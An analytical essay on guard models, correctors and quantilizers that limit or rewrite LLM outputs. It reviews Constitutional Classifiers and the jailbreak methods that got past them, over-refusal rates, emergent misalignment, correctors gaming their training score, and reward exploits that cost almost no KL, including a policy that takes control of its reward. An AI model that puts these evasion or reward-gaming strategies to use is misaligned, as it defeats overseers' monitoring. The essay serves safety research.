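A guard that accepts a fraction a of answers makes no answer more than 1/a times as likely. If it accepts 90 percent of answers, the largest increase is a factor of 1.11. If it accepts 1 percent, the factor is 100. Every accepted answer gains by the same factor, so the KL divergence is the logarithm of 1/a, which is 0.11 nats at 90 percent acceptance and 4.6 nats at 1 percent. The average and worst-case increases in log probability are therefore the same, whereas they could differ greatly for a corrector of logits.

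A fixed cap on the likelihood ratio is most restrictive where the base model behaves worst, but a cap of 1/a, where a is the fraction of answers the guard accepts, rises as the guard rejects more. If 99 percent of the base model's answers to a request are harmful, a perfect guard accepts the other 1 percent, and the resulting cap of 100 is just enough to replace all the harmful answers with harmless ones.

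The drawback is that the guard determines $a$, so a faulty guard loosens its own limit by rejecting more. If it rejects everything except one answer, the system will eventually return that answer, provided the base model can produce it. Allowing at most $n$ tries before a refusal prevents this, because no answer can then become more than $n$ times as likely. With five tries and an acceptance rate of 1 percent, the largest increase is a factor of 4.9, compared with 100 without a cap.

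Trying again also gives the guard more chances to miss a harmful answer, so refusing is far safer when most of the base model's answers to a request are harmful. Suppose again that 99 percent of the answers are harmful, and that the guard misses 5 percent of those. With a fixed refusal, the user gets a harmful answer about 5 percent of the time. With unlimited tries, this rises to 83 percent, because the harmful answers that get past the guard outnumber the harmless ones by about five to one.

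Choosing the safest of several answers has a different weakness. If 99 percent of the base model's answers are harmful, a batch of ten contains no harmless answer 90 percent of the time, so the guard has nothing good to choose. (Quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring share of a base model's options, obey the same kind of ratio bound.)

### Harm by refusal

A guard that can only block answers can still do harm. Suppose the base model recommends each of two equally good medicines half the time, and the guard blocks every answer that recommends the second. Half the users get a refusal, and everyone who gets an answer hears about the first medicine. If the base model tries again after each block, every user hears about the first medicine. The guard has decided which medicine users hear about, even though it has made no answer more than twice as likely.

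The effect grows when an agent takes many actions and the guard checks each one. If the agent faces ten choices between two equally likely actions, and the guard rejects one each time, a sequence that had a 1 in 1,024 chance becomes certain, even though the guard never proposed an action.

Refusing too much, or over-refusal, is the more common fault. Even a guard that blocks few requests may be wrong about most of the ones it blocks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the guard blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests and only 0.04 percent of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 0.05 percent of all requests, and about four-fifths of those are harmless. The mistakes may also fall on a few people. If biologists send 1 percent of all requests and all the blocked requests are theirs, the guard blocks about 5 percent of their requests.

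### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial conversations based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. The version it published in 2025 had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. That version refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and increased computation by 23 percent, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successor.

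People who attacked the earlier system found two general ways past it. They scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text so that the request classifier missed it, or they had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked answers without the questions. The new guard therefore checks the question and answer together as the model writes, and can stop the answer partway.

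Reading everything this way increased computation by half, so Cunningham and colleagues added a screening stage that needs much less. In the final system, this stage is a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the base model's activations at each token into a score for harm. The base model has already computed those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one 27-billion-parameter model, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier. When the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

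To test each design, Cunningham and colleagues had people try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if, for more than five of the questions, it got at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
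|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Same, with a small screening classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. If the previous generation added 23 percent to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1 percent.

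The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. It sets the final design's rate of 0.05 percent, which comes from a month of scoring real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 0.38 percent for the original 2025 system, but the paper's own rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073 percent. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. These figures count every refusal, justified or not, so the final design's false refusals are at most 0.05 percent of traffic and could be much lower. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so its mistakes probably fall disproportionately on scientists.

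The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the final system. If the system had been no better than the previous generation, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. None of their attacks got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Expert testers outside the main programme found an attack that did this to the version with a small screening classifier, though it took substantial effort and automated tools.

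Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's guards also work in two stages. A fast classifier detects whether the subject is, for example, biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the content.

By November 2026 Anthropic had decided that its guards were not good enough for its newest models. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the developers' safeguards and how they test them. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is separate from the delay in training the company's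 next model. A guard that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for a stronger one, even if it works as well as before, since each answer that gets past it could do more damage.

### Checking one claim at a time

In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), the guard checks each claim as the model finishes it, so that one bad sentence doesn't cause the whole answer to be rejected. A claim here is any stretch of text above a minimum length that ends where a full stop or a new line is likely. If the guard's confidence that the text so far is safe is too low, the system deletes the latest claim and the base model writes another.

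Picking the safest of ten complete answers took more than 40 seconds per request. The claim-by-claim method took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 when the guard stored its earlier computations. It also had the lowest risk scores of the six methods tested.

The method of Kang and colleagues redraws only the latest claim and never reconsiders earlier ones, so its answers do not have the same probabilities as they would if whole answers were redrawn until the guard accepted one. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that the probabilities are the same, and the 1/a bound would apply if they were.

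Suppose an answer has two claims. The base model opens with A or B, each half the time, and the guard accepts both openings. After A, the guard accepts every continuation, but after B it accepts only 1 percent. If the system redraws whole answers, 99 percent of the accepted ones begin with A, because almost everything that begins with B fails. If it redraws only the latest claim, half the answers still begin with B, and the base model then writes about 100 continuations, on average, until one passes. Acceptable answers that begin with B rise from 0.5 percent of the base model's output to 50 percent of the system's. That is a hundredfold increase, where the theorem would allow only a twofold one. (The proof inserts the missing factor without deriving it.)

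The correct cap is the product of 1/a over all the claims, where a is the guard's acceptance share for each claim. For 20 claims that the guard accepts 90 percent of the time, the product is 8.2. The product can be far larger if the answer takes a turn after which most continuations are bad, because the method then keeps trying instead of going back. If the guard misses 5 percent of harmful continuations, an answer that begins with B ends harmfully 83 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of unlimited tries.

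When the system gets stuck, it changes the base model's stored activations, for instance by adding random noise, to produce different text. All later text comes from an altered model, so the cap no longer holds.

### What a statistical certificate assumes

C-SafeGen also certifies the average risk of the system's answers, and this certificate doesn't depend on the faulty theorem. The developers run the system on a sample of prompts, average the risk scores of its answers, and use a standard inequality to bound the true average. If 1,000 prompts produce an average risk of zero, the true average is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If they produce an average of 5 percent, the bound is about 7 percent.

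The certificate relies on risk scores from a guard model, which is a serious weakness. The scores are the guard's estimates of how unsafe each answer is, and they can be wrong. If the guard that filters the answers also scores them, a type of harm it cannot detect will pass the filter and then count as safe in the certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier. The certificate also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, and they warn that new kinds of attack could violate this assumption.

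*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies a guard's error rate against correct labels instead. The method uses the same examples for training and certification. This normally makes the results look too good, since a guard can memorise its training examples, so the method keeps the trained part too small to memorise much.

Lamb and colleagues start with an existing guard and train an adapter that takes very few bits to write down. For Llama Guard 3, a guard with eight billion parameters, the smallest adapter needed 80 bits, down from 576 before they made all the layers share one scaling factor. There are only 2⁸⁰ adapters of that length, so probably none of them would do well on thousands of examples by luck. By a simple version of this argument, with 10,000 labelled examples and 95 percent confidence, the true error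 rate of an 80-bit adapter is at most about 5 percentage points above its training error rate, compared with about 14 points for a 576-bit adapter. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter inequality.

A corrector's small size makes its average performance easier to predict but does not limit its authority. The prediction holds only while the mix of prompts and answers stays the same, so developers have to recalculate the certificate if a change to the base model, its instructions, its sampling method or the prompts alters that mix. Even if the sample includes attacks, an attacker who searches for the guard's remaining mistakes creates a different mix of prompts from the one sampled.

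Tyukin and colleagues separately bound how often their corrector accepts a wrong label and how often it rejects a correct one. The corrector reduces each image's features to one number and rejects the classifier's label if that number falls below a threshold. They set the threshold to reject, say, 95 percent of the classifier's known mistakes. With 100 known mistakes, their formula guarantees that the corrector rejects at least 78 percent of new mistakes. With 1,000, the guarantee rises to 89 percent.

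A similar formula bounds how often the corrector accepts correct labels, and that bound can be much worse. If 40 percent of the correct labels also fall below the threshold, the corrector rejects about 40 percent of the classifier's good work. Raising the threshold catches more mistakes but also rejects more correct labels. The guarantees require that new cases come from the same source as the sample, and that nobody used the sample to build the classifier. Tyukin and colleagues applied the method to photographs of broken pottery, which don't change in response to the corrector. The first requirement may fail for a guard model, because people trying to get past it change their inputs in response.

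### Rewriting the answer

Aligner, the module that rewrites the answers of other models, has none of these limits on its output. Ji and colleagues say that it learns "correctional residuals", meaning the differences between a worse answer and a better one. Unlike a robot's residual policy, however, Aligner doesn't add a correction that a designer could cap. It writes the whole answer afresh, one token at a time, and has to copy whatever should stay the same. If $\mu(y'\,|\,y,x)$ is the probability that it turns answer $y$ to question $x$ into $y'$, the user receives $y'$ with probability

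$$\pi'(y'\,|\,x)=\sum_y \mu(y'\,|\,y,x)\,\pi(y\,|\,x)$$

where π is the base model. Nothing prevents μ from assigning a probability of 1 to some terrible answer for every $y$, in which case π has no influence at all.

Training keeps the rewrites close to the originals. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4, another large model and human annotators revise about 50,000 answers, leaving unchanged those that already met their principles. Before training Aligner on these revisions, they trained it to copy some of the answers word for word. This warm-up improved the final results, though the best amount was hard to determine. The tendency to copy that Aligner learns this way may fail on an unusual question or after bad training.

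Aligner's seven-billion-parameter version raised average helpfulness across the eleven base models by 68.9 percent according to the paper's abstract, but by 21.9 percent according to its main text. The larger figure matches the average for tests of empathy and reasoning, and the smaller one matches the average for two sets of safety questions, on which harmlessness rose by 23.8 percent. These percentages come from comparing the corrected answers with the originals.

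Unlike blocking, rewriting can also repair over-refusal. Some of GPT-4's refusals scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and Aligner improved them by adding information. But Aligner made some models less helpful on one of the safety sets. The helpfulness of Llama 2 70B's answers fell by 6.6 percent there, and its makers had already trained that model for safety.

*Stream Aligner*, a 2025 follow-up by Lou, Ji and colleagues, corrects one sentence at a time. The base model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the base model continues from the result as if it had written it. In an algebra problem, for instance, the corrector can fix a wrong formula and leave the remaining steps to the base model.

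A two-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama 2 70B's helpfulness by up to 41.2 percent and its harmlessness by up to 36 percent. Harmlessness kept rising as the corrector handled more sentences, but helpfulness eventually fell because the answers became too long. A corrector can therefore make answers worse by correcting too often, even when each correction looks like an improvement.

A corrector that works sentence by sentence leaves more of the answer to the base model, but its authority is still not capped. It may replace every sentence, and one altered sentence can redirect the rest of the answer. A designer could reject any rewrite that changes more than a tenth of the words. This rule would stop wholesale replacement but still allow small, disastrous edits, such as reversing a warning's meaning by deleting the word "not".

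### Rewriting only when something is wrong

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module called a router, which classifies each answer as harmless or as showing one of six kinds of harm, such as profanity, social bias or violence. If the router finds no harm, the system can return the original answer unchanged. Otherwise, the system switches on an adapter trained for the kind of harm it found, and the adapter rewrites the answer. Developers can add or remove an adapter without retraining the others, but they have to retrain the router.

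The router and the adapters reuse computations that the base model has stored, so the delay before a correction starts stays constant as a conversation gets longer, instead of growing as it does with ordinary LoRA adapters. However, the adapters save this time only when they correct the model they were trained on, whereas Aligner can work with any model.

The router scored above 80 percent on a measure that combines how many harms it finds with how many of its alarms are right. It has two billion parameters and performed about as well as, or better than, a 12-billion-parameter model that the researchers had only instructed to classify harms. But another guard model, Granite Guardian, labelled the data, so the score measures how well the router agrees with that guard.

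The rewriting adapters added little, since the same Granite models did about as well without them when asked to correct the harm. The judges in this test also assessed only the harm in question, so an irrelevant answer could win by being inoffensive. The router, which leaves harmless answers unchanged, may be the most useful part of the system. When the router flags an answer, the adapter can write anything, as Aligner can, and it addresses only one kind of harm even if the answer contains several.

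### When the guard understands less than the base model

Guards are usually smaller than the models they monitor, because checking every answer with an equally large model would take a lot of compute. Anthropic, for example, fine-tuned versions of Claude Haiku, its small model, to guard Claude Opus 4. A capable base model might write something that the user understands but the guard fails to interpret.

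The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, finding the two large primes whose product is a given 200-digit number is very hard, but multiplying them to check the result is easy. A guard may not even need to check that an answer is correct. To block instructions for making a weapon, it only has to recognise what they are for, without judging whether they would work.

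Some evidence supports this reply. Ji and colleagues argue that correcting an existing answer is easier to learn than writing a good one, and their seven-billion-parameter module made GPT-4's answers 26.9 percent more harmless. When GPT-4 revised its own answers, the gain was 10 or 15 percent, depending on the method. In Lou and colleagues' experiments, an eight-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama 3 70B's mathematics score by 3.5 percent, and a 70-billion-parameter corrector raised it by 3.6 percent. The difference was probably so small because the base model supplied most of the mathematics in both cases.

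Aligner made weaker models' answers more truthful, by nearly 12 percent in one case, but all three sizes of Aligner made GPT-4's answers less truthful, by 0.2 to 1.2 percent. A corrector can hardly fix a factual error if it lacks the relevant knowledge, and it may introduce errors into correct answers.

None of these base models deliberately hid its faults, and checking is much harder when an author does. A programmer can plant a security hole in 10,000 lines of code in a few minutes, and a reviewer may take days to find it. The attackers who had Claude disguise its answers exploited the same advantage. For now, disguising answers makes them less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly in the normal way, but only 32.3 percent under one such attack and 49 percent under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that better disguises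 exist, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find them. More capable models may also lose less accuracy when they disguise their answers.

Reading the base model's activations may reduce the guard's disadvantage. The probe in Anthropic's final system can use information the base model has computed about a conversation, including information a smaller classifier would miss. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. But the probe still needs labelled examples for training, and the quality of those labels limits its accuracy.

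A weak guard can stay safe by blocking any answer it can't evaluate, but the blocked answers will include the most advanced ones, which are often the reason for using a powerful model.

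## Whether a limited corrector can still pursue a goal of its own

Better training should make a guard misjudge fewer answers. But if a corrector's training score differs from what its designers wanted, better training can make things worse, because the corrector gets better at the wrong task. Saying that such a corrector has its own agenda can mean that, over many steps, its corrections raise its training score and make the results worse by its designers' standards. An observer could measure this pattern, and the description need not imply feelings or intentions.

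Suppose a corrector edits a tutoring model's answers, and its training score is the number of messages each student sends, which the designers chose because interested students ask more questions. If the corrector makes ordinary errors, such as garbling a hint now and then, some students ask again and others give up, so these errors have no consistent effect on the score. But if it regularly cuts the last step from explanations, students have to ask for it, sessions get longer, and the students learn less in an hour. Each cut looks like a minor slip, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the score with what the students learned.

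Two other signs would make ordinary error a less likely explanation. One is that some corrections lower the score at first and raise it only many steps later. The other is that when the designers block one way of raising the score, the corrector switches to another without further training, which a fixed bad habit would not do. For example, if the designers restored the missing steps, the corrector might start ending each answer with a puzzle.

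### Which kinds of training reward planning

In imitation learning, designers train the module to reproduce examples of good corrections. Its score at each step depends only on how closely its correction matches the example, so it gets no extra credit for making later steps easier. The same is true of one-step scoring, because a person or a judge model rates each correction as soon as the module makes it, and later events don't change the rating. Long-horizon reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a whole conversation or task, so a module can gain from a correction that lowers its immediate reward but increases later rewards.

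For example, one correction might earn 1 point now and lead to 0.5 points at each of the next nine steps, for a total of 5.5. Another might earn nothing now but lead the base model into a pattern that earns 1 point at each of those steps, for a total of 9. One-step scoring favours the first correction, while long-horizon training favours the second because of its effect on the base model's later behaviour.

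As in the residual MDP, the frozen base model is part of the corrector's environment, so long-horizon training rewards the corrector for exploiting regularities in how the base model responds. The corrector has to learn these regularities to find the higher-reward correction. It can plan through the base model by making a small change early and relying on the base model's later responses to carry out the rest of the plan.

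Training a corrector by imitation or one-step scoring doesn't directly reward it for pursuing a goal of its own, but doesn't rule that out. If the example corrections came from a system that was pursuing a long-term score, a good imitator will copy its strategy. A one-step score can also include a forecast of later results. The ideal logit correction that Cohen, Samanta and colleagues derived rates each token by the average result of all the ways the base model might finish the answer, so a corrector trained to match it one token at a time would still favour tokens for their later effects. Designers can also reward long-term effects by accident, for example by training 20 correctors on one-step scores and keeping the one whose users return most often.

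Designers can't simply avoid long-horizon training, because many useful corrections take time to help. A robot may have to shift its grip now to fit a peg into a hole 50 steps later, and planning ahead like this is harmful only when the reward is wrong.

### Whether a small module is too weak to plan

A module with few parameters could still pursue a plan worth worrying about. It can't store a detailed model of the world, but it can draw on what the base model already does well, as Morris and colleagues showed by training only 13 parameters. The training method made a large difference. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91 percent on school mathematics, while imitation of worked solutions reached 83 percent. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95 and 84 percent. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

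Morris and colleagues suggest that the reason is the amount of information a module must absorb under each method. A worked solution contains hundreds of tokens, and imitation gives them all equal weight, including incidental wording. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which records only whether the attempt succeeded. If this explanation is correct, a module's small size restricts imitation much more than reinforcement learning, the kind of training that can reward planning. But the experiment rewarded only single answers to mathematics problems, and the Qwen models may have encountered similar problems before. The result therefore shows that a small module can unlock a skill, but does not show that it can plan.

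The corrector in the silent-teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues is a closer case. It has a single trained layer of about 393 million weights, less than 1 percent of Mixtral's, which reads the last three hidden layers of the frozen Mixtral model and adds a number to each of 32,000 logits. Apart from a final step that enforces the KL budget, the layer can compute only weighted sums, so it can't search through possible futures while it runs. Six million training steps of trial and error had already done that search, so the finished layer only had to recognise the stage of the conversation from Mixtral's activations and raise the logits of the right tokens.

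A strategy learned in training may fail in a new situation, and the corrector would then need a new plan. A small module probably can't work one out alone, but it might get one from a base model that reasons in writing, by changing a few tokens early in the reasoning so that the model works towards a different goal. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

### Broad misbehaviour from very small changes

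Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model learns from narrow bad examples. For instance, training on insecure code can lead to hostile answers on other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 as evidence that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest ordinary size, can cause it. Such an adapter measures how far its input points in one direction and adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, it has 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million.

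Drake and Eberstadt repeated their insecure-code experiment with adapters of different ranks and collected 800 answers for each rank. A judge model classed 10.4 percent of the answers as both coherent and misaligned at rank 1, 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. The smallest adapters caused the most broad misbehaviour, although they were no better at learning to write insecure code. When the base model had 7 or 14 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, the rate of coherent, misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank.

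Adding a single direction to a model's activations can also produce some of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt computed the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in one model and added it to the activations of another model that shared only the first, general stage of its training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent when they added random directions of the same length.

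Steering a model away from a misaligned direction during training can make it more misaligned. In one experiment, after all of a model's weights were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, about 24 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Steering it away from the misaligned direction throughout training raised that share to about 50 percent, while steering it along random directions did not increase the share. A direction limit that helps while a model runs may therefore do harm if designers apply it during training.

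Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found a much larger effect from a few vectors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference between their activations. They then added three times this difference to the original model's activations at four of its 64 layers. Without the vectors, the original model gave no harmful answers on StrongREJECT or on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. With them, it gave harmful answers to 23 percent of the StrongREJECT requests and 35 percent of the HEx-PHI requests. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers less often, to 20 and 29 percent.

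Limiting how long the corrector acts would not have prevented this, because the vectors were active only while the model read the request and wrote the next three tokens. A limit on the vectors' size might have prevented it. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength in a separate test, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3 percent at a strength of 1 and 37 percent at 2.5. It fell to zero at a strength of 5, but only because the text had become incoherent. Direction mattered as well as size, since vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

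Other results suggest that emergent misalignment is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it by training one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. Training on just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse it. Further training on risky advice brought it back only when the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, because the safe ones were originally much longer. The adapter also had little effect on StrongREJECT, unlike the vectors that Cao and colleagues used. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment for identical answers changed substantially with a different judge or threshold.

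Emergent misalignment is evidence that a tiny module can change behaviour far outside its training examples, but not that the module has a goal of its own. A fixed vector adds the same numbers whatever happens in the conversation, and none of these studies measured whether the misaligned answers helped increase a score over many steps.

### Quantilizers

If a corrector may be optimising the wrong score, designers can limit how hard it optimises. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take or the answers a base model might give. It ranks them by the proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks at random from what remains. With $q$ = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. With $q$ = 1, it imitates the base distribution,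 and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

If $D(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, the quantilizer's probability is

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

(An action that straddles the cut-off keeps part of its probability.) No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

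$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

so the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, this means at most 10 times the cost for $q$ = 0.1 and at most 100 times for $q$ = 0.01. Designers don't have to know what the cost is, or even that it exists.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for making money on the stock market, and one of them would crash the market, at a cost of $1 million that the proxy reward leaves out. Picking a plan at random has an expected cost of $1,000. If the crash plan scores highest, a maximizer always picks it, at a cost of $1 million. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so its expected cost is $10,000, 10 times that of picking from all the plans.

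The guarantee fails if the proxy leaves out benefits as well as costs. Suppose half the plans have a hidden cost of $100 and the other half a hidden benefit of $100, so the base distribution's average is zero. If the costly half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.5 always picks a costly plan and loses $100, although the guarantee would limit its expected loss to twice the base average, which is zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizers give the best guarantee when the hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

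Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but it earned reward for leaning forward, so a maximizer learned to lean and fall over. In another, a car earned reward for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, which scored points indefinitely. Carey's quantilizers imitated the best-scoring human games and outperformed the maximizer on the true goal in all three tasks.

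Carey's quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation of all the human games. Imitating the top 1 percent was much better in the hopping task, but quantilizing was somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks with a theoretical guarantee. The quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of games, so they only approximated the distribution in the theory.

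### Two objections to quantilizers

One objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a short output. An optimizer limited to 10 bits of output can choose one of 1,024 options. If those options are random draws from the base distribution, the best of them will typically be in about the top 1/1,024, so the optimizer does about as well on the proxy reward as a quantilizer with $q$ = 1/1,024. In general, the matching number of bits is log₂(1/$q$). Ten bits are too few to specify a complicated plan, but in a rich enough environment they might be enough to start a program that carries one out. Safety researchers have not been satisfied with output restrictions as a way to control a powerful AI, so on this view they shouldn't be satisfied with quantilizers either.

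This equivalence concerns how well the two systems score, and it holds only if the base distribution gives every strategy with a short description a reasonable probability, as a random computer program would. If the base distribution is what people do, and people start a dangerous program one time in a billion, the quantilizer does so at most about one time in a million, while an optimizer that can output any 10-bit message has no such limit. The objection is therefore strongest when the base model readily gives some probability to simple strategies that no person would use.

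The other objection is that a series of likely steps can form an unlikely plan. If a quantilizer picks from the top 90 percent at each of 100 steps, no step becomes more than 1.11 times as likely, but the whole sequence can become almost 38,000 times as likely. MIRI also notes in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The obvious remedy is to quantilize whole plans instead of single steps. This again limits the increase to a factor of $1/q$, but it requires drawing many complete plans from the base distribution and judging them before acting. For $q$ = 0.01, that is about 100 plans for each one in the top group. If the world reacts in unexpected ways, the chosen plan may no longer suit it, and planning again starts a new round of quantilizing.

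### Gaining reward at almost no KL cost

A long-horizon corrector usually has a KL penalty or budget instead of a cap on the likelihood ratio. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what such a corrector can do when its reward is inaccurate. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the real value of an answer and $X$ is the error in the score. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

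An error has a heavy tail if the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as 1/t³ does. A policy can exploit such an error while behaving exactly like the base model nearly all the time. It raises the total chance of answers with errors above $t$ to $c/t$, for a fixed $c$. Those answers score more than $t$ each, so they add at least about $c$ to the average reward. As $t$ grows, they become so rare that the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

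The table shows what it takes to raise the average reward by about 10 points in this way. The base model's chance of an error above $t$ is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Size of error, t | How often the policy produces it | KL cost with a heavy tail | KL cost with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percent | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 percent | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
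| 1,000,000 | 0.001 percent | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can gain its 10 extra points of reward with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Its answers have about the same real value as the base model's, since all but one in 100,000 are ordinary. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. No KL limit, however tight, prevents it, but a limit does keep the exploited answers rare. High reward is therefore not evidence that the corrector is helping, and the harm from the rare answers depends on what they contain.

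The same weakness affects a strict quantilizer. Kwa and colleagues also studied a policy that keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer selects. If the errors in the proxy reward have a sufficiently heavy tail and are independent of real value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average real value back to the base model's. Almost all the answers that pass do so because of a huge error, so they are no better than average. A smaller $q$ would then increase the possible harm without increasing the benefit.

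If the errors and the real value are independent and both have light tails, and the real value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the real value grow without limit. But independence often fails. Earlier experiments found that real value falls when optimisation goes too far, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors also tend to be bad in other ways.

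They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best text they found in 1 percent of answers would take 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, too little for a corrector to benefit from exploiting it. A stronger search might find texts worth exploiting, and these models are small by current standards.

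The remedy is a reward with a light tail or an upper limit. If no answer can score more than 100, an answer that appears 0.001 percent of the time adds at most 0.001 points to the average. The limit must apply to each answer's score, because a policy can reach a limit on the average with a few enormous scores while keeping its KL divergence near zero. But bounding the reward can distort it. Financial returns have heavy tails, so a trading agent with a bounded reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

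Another proposal, from Laidlaw and colleagues in 2024, is to limit how far the policy changes the situations it reaches rather than the actions it takes. Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL limit on situations has the same weakness.

### Why a limit measured from an imitator may fail

A bounded reward does not answer Cohen and colleagues' objection to KL limits. Their argument concerns a reference model that is an ideal imitator of trustworthy people. This model considers every possible computer program as an explanation of those people's behaviour, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

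Any program that explains the people's behaviour so far has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to a strategy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, because the event hasn't happened. If the variant is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns the reward-seeking strategy a probability of at least about one in a million. A policy that follows this strategy diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats, however long the strategy lasts and even if none of the people would ever have followed it.

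The extra length depends on how simply someone can describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward. More training data hardly helps. It makes the simplest event that has never happened harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly. An agent could also behave exactly like the imitator until the event, using none of its KL budget, and then use all of it.

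One argument is that the surest way for an advanced agent acting in the real world to get nearly the highest reward may be to take control of how people assign it. A loose KL budget would not prevent this. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it. It also assumes an imitator that no computer can fully run. A small corrector would need the base model's help to carry out anything so ambitious.

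Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance would be worse than KL, and they don't conclude that designers should replace KL with another distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 would let an agent raise the chance of an action from zero to 1 percent, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL limit never permits an action that has zero probability under the reference.

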